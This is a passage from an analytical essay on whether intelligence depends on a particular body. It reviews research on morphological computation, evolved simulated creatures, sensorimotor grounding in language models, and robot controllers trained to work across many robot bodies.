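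Vincent Müller and Matej Hoffmann examined four standard examples in 2017 and concluded that the name is usually wrong, because the body's contribution is rarely computation in any useful sense. An engineer can calculate how a passive walker's legs will move, but the legs just fall and swing. Nobody gives them a problem or reads off an answer. Müller and Hoffmann prefer to say that some bodies make control easier and others make perception easier. *The body is not there to compute* (2025), a comment on a more recent paper about robots, states the objection in its title.

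They accept that bodies do occasionally compute. In 2015 Kohei Nakajima and colleagues described a soft silicone arm in water, with sensors that measured how it bent. A motor moved the base of the arm according to a sequence of input numbers. A program then multiplied each sensor reading by a trained weight and added up the results. The arm's shape partly depended on its earlier movements, so this sum could reproduce calculations that used past inputs as well as the current one. The system has a definite input and an output that can be right or wrong.

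*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) defends a much broader use of the word "compute", arguing that a computer chip also computes because of how its materials are arranged, so it is inconsistent to say that brains and chips compute but bodies can't. This is a good reason not to rule out computation in bodies, but it doesn't show that a passive walker is computing. If every object that obeys the laws of physics computes, the word no longer distinguishes a calculator from a falling stone.

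The dispute over the word "computation" doesn't affect the plug-in brain picture, because a leg that swings forward by itself leaves less for a controller to learn whether or not the swing is a computation. But Müller and Hoffmann's objection undermines the idea that a task requires a fixed amount of computation, which engineers can divide between brain and body as they like. An awkward body can create control problems that a better one wouldn't.

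### Evolving bodies that learn quickly

If bodies affect how much there is to learn, evolution should be able to find bodies that make learning easier. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues tested this in simulation in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021). Their creatures had a round head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, with motors at the joints. The rules allowed about 10¹⁸ bodies, all with matching left and right sides.

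Each run started with 576 random bodies. A separate neural network learned to control each body by reinforcement learning over 5 million steps. The program repeatedly picked four creatures at random, took the one with the highest reward at the end of training, and made a copy with a small change, such as an extra pair of limbs or a heavier body. The copy inherited only the body, and its network started again with random weights, so any inherited improvement had to come from the body.

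The creatures evolved in three environments. Some only had to cross flat ground, others crossed hills, steps and rubble, and a third group also had to push a box to a target. For each environment, Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from three runs combined, gave them new random networks, and trained them on eight test tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the hardest environment did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks.

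The team also measured how long creatures took to reach a fixed level of reward. Within ten generations, the average time among the best creatures had halved, although evolution had selected them only for their performance at the end of training. In one family line, an eighth-generation creature finished training twice as good as its first-generation ancestor, and reached the ancestor's final level in a fifth of the time.

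These times exaggerate the change in learning speed, because a creature with a higher maximum passes any fixed level sooner. Suppose two creatures both close half of the remaining gap to their own maximum every million steps. After 5 million steps, the ancestor reaches 97 per cent of its maximum. A descendant with twice the maximum reaches that level in just under a million steps, about a fifth of the time, even though it learns at the same relative rate.

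The test tasks provide better evidence, because the advantage of bodies from harder environments grew when Gupta and colleagues cut the training to a million steps. If these bodies had only allowed a higher maximum reward, stopping early should have narrowed the gap. More successful bodies also tended to be more stable and use less energy, which suggests that they helped in the same way as the body of McGeer's walker, though this is only a correlation.

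*Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) used another measure. It calculated how much each simulated robot improved through learning, then compared robots whose bodies had evolved with robots whose brains had evolved in fixed bodies:

benefit of the evolved body = (after − before, evolved body) − (after − before, fixed body)

The difference grew over the generations, so the evolution of the controllers alone can't explain it. This measure can also increase because a body has a higher maximum, so it doesn't isolate the speed of learning.

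Both experiments support part of the plug-in brain picture, because networks that started with random weights learned to control many different bodies. They also suggest why success in ordinary bodies may be misleading. In the experiments, evolution selected bodies partly for how well a particular kind of learner could use them. If the same happened to animals, a newborn could quickly learn to control its own body with very little built into its brain, yet do badly in a body that evolution had never tested with such a learner.

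### What language models learn without a body

Language models learn mostly from text and, in some cases, images, so they can be used to test a strong version of the most radical claim, that a mind needs bodily experience to have concepts like ours. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests comparing how systems with and without bodily or sensory experience represent the same concepts. If the representations don't measurably differ, there is little reason to think that this experience matters for those concepts.

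*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings covered general features, such as how exciting something is or how easy it is to imagine. Others covered how much people experience it through a particular sense or through actions with a particular part of the body. For example, "flower" might be rated on how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving the torso.

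For each feature, the team checked whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which the team found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini combined |
|---|---|---|
| General | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

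Agreement was therefore weakest on the features most closely connected with the body. Learning from images seems to help. GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images as well as text, improved on the same companies' text-only models mainly on features related to vision. But the newer models also differed in other ways that the companies had not fully disclosed, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

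The weak results for movement have two possible explanations. People may need to move to form these concepts, or they may write less about which muscles they use, because readers already know that kicking involves a leg. Only the first explanation supports the claim that a mind needs a body, and the study's results are consistent with both.

A later experiment suggests that models contained more sensory and motor information than their ratings showed. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained the small model GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. For each pair of test words, they calculated how much the two words' sensory and motor ratings differed. Training raised the correlation between the model's differences and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings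 raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, even though the Dutch data covered only the senses, not movement.

The training gave the model no ratings for the test words, so it must already have had relevant information about them. The training mainly taught it how to turn that information into human-like ratings. This may also be why training on multiple-choice questions about the senses, which gave the model no practice at rating, helped much less.

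Newer and larger models show a similar gap between what they can report and what they bring up unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into categories and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions or inner states. People responded to German words and models to English translations, which might explain part of this gap, but a second experiment with different words and categories produced a similar result.

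When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words on 14 features, including touch, movement and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated human limit of 0.89. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing. So the models largely have the information, but when they answer freely, they don't use it as people do.

Defenders of language models reply that text carries other people's bodily experience. Xu and colleagues discuss the suggestion that language can act as a "surrogate 'body'", and point to people born blind, who learn a great deal about colour from what others say. I think this reply answers the strong claim that each learner needs its own body to acquire any human-like concepts. It works less well against the claim that bodies supply the data, because people with bodies wrote the text. Learning this way is also very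 inefficient. By one estimate, a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

A model can rate "grasp" as strongly connected with the hand without being able to pick up a cup, so these studies can't show whether it could control a body. Researchers have to connect networks to robots to find out.

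## One trained controller for many robots

When researchers train a network to control a robot, the resulting policy usually works only on that robot. The most obvious reason is that different robots need different numbers of outputs. A policy for a four-legged robot with 12 motors has 12 outputs, while a humanoid robot may need 20 or more.

Even robots with the same number of motors can need different commands. Suppose two arms each have a shoulder and an elbow. One has a 40 cm upper arm and a 30 cm forearm, and the other has these lengths reversed. If both point the upper arm straight ahead and bend the elbow 90 degrees to the left, the first hand ends up 40 cm forward and 30 cm to the left, and the second ends up 30 cm forward and 40 cm to the left. The hands are 14 cm apart, so one could miss a cup that the other would reach. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two real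 arms, Piper and Piper-X, that differ in structure but have the same sensors and the same number of joint readings. A policy could run on either arm, but the size of its input wouldn't indicate which one it was moving.

Weight also matters, since a heavy arm takes longer to stop than a light one. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), a new arm differs from the old one even if engineers keep the cameras, the objects and the hand's starting position the same. It looks different in the camera images, may have a different number or arrangement of joints, and can reach different places.

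Policies also come to depend on specific features of the body they trained on. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) describes a policy that learned to turn a cube in a simulated Allegro hand, mainly by using the hand's sideways joints. The policy failed almost completely on two other hands that lacked such joints.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems if the policy only chooses where the hand should go and a standard calculation finds the joint angles. *EmbodiSteer* (2026) reports that a policy of this kind averaged an 89.7 per cent success rate across nine arms. With obstacles, its success rate fell to 22.2 per cent, and the arms often collided with things. Two arms can hold their hands in the same place with their elbows in very different places, so a policy that ignores the rest of the arm can't steer it round an obstacle.

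### Making one network fit many bodies

The simplest way to connect one network to many bodies is to give it a fixed list of slots, enough for the joints of any robot it will control. Robots with fewer joints leave some slots empty.

A more flexible design handles each joint separately. Nico Bohlinger and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes an enlarged version. For every joint j, the network receives a description, d, and a current reading, o. The description is a list of 18 numbers, which include the joint's position, the axis it turns around, how far it can bend and how strong its motor is. The reading consists of the joint's angle, its speed and the last command it received. In simplified form, the network calculates

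z = Σ w(dⱼ) × f(oⱼ)

and then, for each joint,

aⱼ = h(dⱼ, oⱼ, z)

The function f turns each joint's reading into a fixed-length list of numbers, and w adjusts that list according to the joint's description. Adding the adjusted lists for all the joints gives z, a summary of the whole body. The function h then combines z with one joint's description and reading to produce the command a for that joint.

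Suppose a leg has three joints whose adjusted lists are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 3). Adding a fourth joint with the list (1, 0) would change the sum to (3, 3), which still has two numbers, so the rest of the network wouldn't need to change. The network learns f, w and h during training and uses the same three functions for every joint of every robot.

Before 2025, researchers had used related designs on fewer or simpler bodies. In 2020 Wenlong Huang, Igor Mordatch and Deepak Pathak trained copies of one small network to control the separate limbs of simulated walkers, with the copies exchanging messages. In 2022 Gilbert Feng and colleagues trained one controller for randomly generated four-legged robots. That same year, a team in Lausanne trained a network to walk in simulated bodies with limbs of varying length and thickness. The network wasn't given these measurements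 but walked as well as a system that was, according to EPFL's *Locomotion modeling evolves with brain-inspired neural networks*. Bohlinger's group had tested its design on only 16 robots.

### A thousand simulated walkers

The 2025 study measured how the number of bodies in training affects performance on new ones. The team's program generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoid, 332 four-legged and 332 six-legged. The program varied the size of their parts, the number of knees in each leg (from none to three) and how far the knees could bend. The team set aside 20 per cent of the robots for testing.

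The team first used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert policy for each training robot. It then recorded about two billion examples of what the experts did and trained a single network to imitate all of them, a technique called distillation. This network also received a description of each robot's joints, so it could learn how the right movement depends on the body.

Training on more bodies improved performance on new ones. Within each kind of robot, training on all the available bodies instead of 5 per cent of them could double the total reward. The gains levelled off at around 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots. For humanoids, which are less stable, performance was still improving at the full set of training bodies.

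Recording more data from the same few bodies was a poor substitute for training on more bodies. With only 5 per cent of the training bodies, quadrupling the data brought the policy close to its best performance, and further data made almost no difference.

The team also tested its policies on a mixture of all three kinds of robot. The policy trained on all three earned two to five times as much reward as policies trained on only one. That isn't surprising, since most of the robots in the mixture were of kinds the narrower policies hadn't been trained on, but it shows that training on hundreds of four-legged bodies doesn't by itself prepare a policy for robots with two or six legs.

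Finally, the team ran the best policy on two real robots without further training. The four-legged Unitree Go2 walked steadily on grass, cobblestones and gravel, and kept walking with a limp when the team restricted one of its knees. The humanoid Unitree H1 walked on a flat laboratory floor, though less well than the Go2. Neither robot was in the training set, but the team had partly based the simulated bodies on them. The most similar simulated humanoid differed in height from the H1 by only about 10 cm. These tests show that the policy can transfer from simulation to a real machine, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform on very unfamiliar bodies.

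### Finding out about a body by moving it

An accurate description of a robot takes work to produce and becomes wrong when a part wears out or breaks. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) describes a controller that does not use such a description. The company trained it on 100,000 simulated bodies and then tested it on robots that were not among them. When the company locked a knee of a four-legged robot, the robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking after two or three seconds. With its lower legs cut off, the robot stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then moved forwards by swinging its thighs more widely.

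In another test, the company started a four-legged robot on its hind legs. It fell at first, but the controller kept a record of the failed attempts, and the robot walked on the third try. All these results come from the company's account of its own videos, which gives no success rates, so they show what the controller can do but not how often it fails.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), a paper from the same company, explains how the adaptation works. The network's input includes a record of up to about 18 seconds of past commands and the movements that followed. Its weights stay fixed, but its commands can change as the record grows. For example, if the network commands a knee to move and it doesn't, the record includes that mismatch. In training, the network was constantly given new bodies to control, and it earned more reward if it adjusted quickly to how each one responded.

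The paper also reports simulations of ten robots absent from training, scored from 0 to 1 by how far each robot moved towards a goal. LocoFormer averaged 0.96, close to the 0.99 of experts trained separately for each robot. A controller that received a description of the body but remembered only about a second of movement averaged 0.78. This controller and LocoFormer also differed in memory, so the gap doesn't show that descriptions are useless. The paper includes demonstrations on real robots but doesn't report how many attempts succeeded or failed.

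Liu and colleagues' claim that their controller can handle any kind of robot body goes well beyond their tests. All ten robots stood on two or four legs, with or without wheels, as the training robots did. The three-legged walk is more impressive because no training robot had three legs, though the robot still had most of a familiar body.

Other controllers do change their connections during use. MIT's *A neural blueprint for human-like intelligence in soft robots* describes one for flexible arms. Some of its connections are trained beforehand, while others keep adjusting as the arm moves. It worked on two arms, one pulled by cables and the other moved by a metal alloy that changes shape. It also remained stable when up to half of an arm's actuators failed.

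### A million robot arms

Walking is a fairly narrow test, because a controller can do it without seeing anything. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to arms that pick up and place objects, and open and close things such as drawers. The policy receives a written instruction, pictures from several cameras and a description of the arm. The description lists each joint's type, position, axis and connections, and the positions of the fingertips. It gives the positions relative to each camera, which helps the network relate the arm to the objects in the picture.

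Fan and colleagues generated the arms at random but kept only the usable ones. About 84 per cent of the candidates failed because their parts collided with one another, and 97.5 per cent of the rest couldn't reach suitable positions for grasping objects. Only about one candidate in 250 passed both tests. The policy therefore trained on an enormous variety of arms, but all of them were physically capable of the task.

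A planning program then moved the arms through tasks in simulated rooms, and the policy learned by imitating the program's successful attempts. The final collection contained about a million attempts by some 800,000 arms. Fan and colleagues held back some arms and rooms from training, then tested the policy on 2,000 tasks in which both the arm and the room were new. The table shows how often it and several other controllers succeeded within 500 steps.

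| Controller | All six kinds of task | The three kinds GPT-6 Astra tried |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| UMI, all cameras | 57.9% | 60.1% |
| UMI, wrist camera only | 21.1% | 20.3% |
| π0.5 | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 41.1% |

OmniAct's large lead over π0.5, a well-known model from the company Physical Intelligence, is hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues used a version of π0.5 trained on one kind of arm, so its low score mostly confirms that ordinary policies transfer badly. UMI is a better comparison because they trained it on the same simulated data as OmniAct. The UMI version with all the cameras lacked only the description of the arm, and it scored within 5.1 percentage points of OmniAct. Most of OmniAct's success on new simulated arms must therefore come from its training data and cameras.

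The number of arms also affected the success rate, which fell by 6.5 points with half the arms and by 26.8 points, to 36.2 per cent, with one eighth of them. Each arm contributed only one or two recordings, so removing arms also removed data. Unlike the walking study, this experiment therefore can't separate the value of more bodies from the value of more data.

Fan and colleagues then tried the policies on two real arms, with no further training for OmniAct. On the Franka Panda, a common arm, OmniAct completed 14 of 20 attempts to move an object, and UMI with all the cameras completed 11. OmniAct had not trained on that arm, but it did about as well as the best policies that had.

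The second arm, an OpenYAM, was much less like the training arms. It had a shorter reach than nearly 99 per cent of them and a gripper that none of the policies had been trained on. OmniAct completed 13 of 20 attempts and UMI completed none. MolmoAct2, a model trained on YAM arms, completed 7. With so few attempts, the difference between 13 and 7 could be luck, but the difference between 13 and none is far too large for that.

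The description of the arm therefore seems to matter most when the arm is unusual. Fan and colleagues draw the same conclusion, though from results on only one physical arm. A policy without the description can partly infer an arm's structure from the pictures, but this may work only when the arm resembles those it was trained on.

OmniAct also adapted its movements to each arm. When an object lay near the limit of a short arm's reach, the policy approached it from the side with the gripper nearly flat, while the OpenYAM could reach the same distance from above. The planning program's demonstrations included grasps from many directions, each feasible for the arm that made it, so the policy had examples of how to match a grasp to a body.

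All the arms in training and testing worked alone. Fan and colleagues leave two-armed robots and humanoids for future research.

### A general AI model as the controller

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, succeeded in 41.1 per cent of its attempts, compared with 10.1 per cent for π0.5 on the same kinds of task, even though π0.5 was built to control robots. Astra chose five steps at a time based on the scene, then used the result to choose the next five. When one solution failed, it tried another. With 1,000 steps instead of 500, its success rate rose to 54.8 per cent.

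Fan and colleagues used a small sample because they had a limited budget for using the model. Astra's percentages correspond to 30 and 40 successes in 73 attempts. This sample is large enough to show that OmniAct did better within 500 steps, but the 9.9-point gap that remained when Astra had twice as long could be chance.

Astra's results support Yudkowsky's point that general reasoning can deal with an unfamiliar machine, but they don't show that a blank learner could do so. Astra's training data probably contained a great deal about arms, tools and drawers, which it could use to correct a failed attempt. Astra was also slow. After 200 steps it had completed 9.6 per cent of the tasks, while OmniAct had completed 43.9 per cent. Several rounds of trial and error would take too long for a robot that has to catch its balance.

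### New tasks on familiar robots

Reports of robots performing tasks "zero-shot", meaning with no further training, can describe quite different achievements. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that the achievement depends on what the researchers left out of the training data. The policy may never have been trained on that robot, or it may have been trained on the robot doing other tasks.

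Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at Physical Intelligence report a result of the second kind in *π0.7*. They trained a model on data from many robots and on videos of people, and it learned to fold shirts with a pair of light arms. Its training also included tasks on a robot with two UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier, but no laundry on that robot. When they tested it on folding shirts with the UR5e arms, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

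For comparison, ten experienced operators controlled the same arms remotely. They had averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded shirts with this one, and they succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The model also changed its technique. On the light arms, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, while the model lowered the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suited the larger arms better. A second model helped by generating pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

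This shows that a network can separate some of what it has learned about a task from what it has learned about a robot and recombine the two, but not that it could control a robot it had never used. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to be sure which tasks are new because their training data is so varied. They generally report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent for unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90 per cent for many familiar ones.

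Google DeepMind similarly claimed in September 2025 that skills its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model had learned on one two-armed robot worked on a humanoid and on a different pair of arms. However, the model's training had included all three robots.

Most developers still collect new data for a new robot. According to *Cloak* (2026), most policies require either this or another trained part added to the network. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets outside developers upload data from their own robots and train the company's models further. The company says that starting from a general model greatly reduces the data they need. This is useful, but well short of a finished controller that works on any robot without further training.

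### Body independence or knowledge of bodies?

The walking policy, Skild's controller and OmniAct can all control robots they never trained on, mainly because they trained on many similar ones. The walking policy and OmniAct also receive a description of the robot's structure. Skild's controller has to work out how a new body responds, but it learned to do this by training on 100,000 other bodies.

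These controllers rely on learned knowledge of bodies, whereas a body-independent learner must start with almost no such knowledge. When engineers connect a trained policy to a new robot, the policy's initial state includes its weights, which already contain a great deal about legs or arms. The policy resembles Chollet's newborn with its human reflexes, except that it is prepared for a whole family of bodies. Within such a family, these results support Yudkowsky's conjecture about practice on randomly generated bodies.

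A defender of the plug-in brain picture could reply that the relevant learner is the untrained network. In the walking study, each expert started with random weights and learned to walk through much the same procedure, whether its body had two, four or six legs. This is better evidence for body independence than anything the finished policy can do.

But the engineers had already done some of the learner's work. They calculated the angle each motor should aim for as

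target angle = standing angle + scale × network output

For a humanoid's knee, the standing angle was 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, and the scale was 0.75. If an untrained network output zero, the motor would already aim for the standing angle. The reward also discouraged joint angles far from the standing pose and a body height far from normal. These settings were separate from the network's weights, and choosing them required knowing what kind of body the network would control.

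The experts also needed a lot of practice. Each four-legged expert trained for about 1.7 billion steps, which at 50 steps a second equals about 13 months of continuous walking. A humanoid expert needed the equivalent of about 32 months. The simulations ran thousands of copies at once, and falls did no damage, whereas a newborn foal has only one body and can be injured by a fall. The study therefore supports the idea that a learner with random weights can master many bodies, but only with far more practice than an animal that didn't know how to move would live long enough to get.

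Training on many bodies greatly reduces the practice needed for the next one, but it can't remove every limit. OmniAct has 12 slots for joints, fingertips and other marked points. An arm that needs more than 12 won't fit, and an octopus's arm has no fixed joints to list. In the terms of the coin example, this is a limit rather than a bias, because engineers would have to redesign the network's inputs before it could learn to control either arm.

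*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that current methods still struggle when a new body fits the network but differs greatly from those in training. Most tests don't let the policy practise in the new body, because researchers want to know whether it works immediately, so the effect of practice is less clear. To find out whether the policy's experience is a bias or a limit, researchers could take a policy trained only on four-legged robots, let it practise in a humanoid body, and compare it with a new network that starts from random weights. If the experienced policy learned faster, some of its knowledge would apply beyond the bodies it came from. If it learned more slowly but eventually caught up, its experience would be a bias that practice can overcome.
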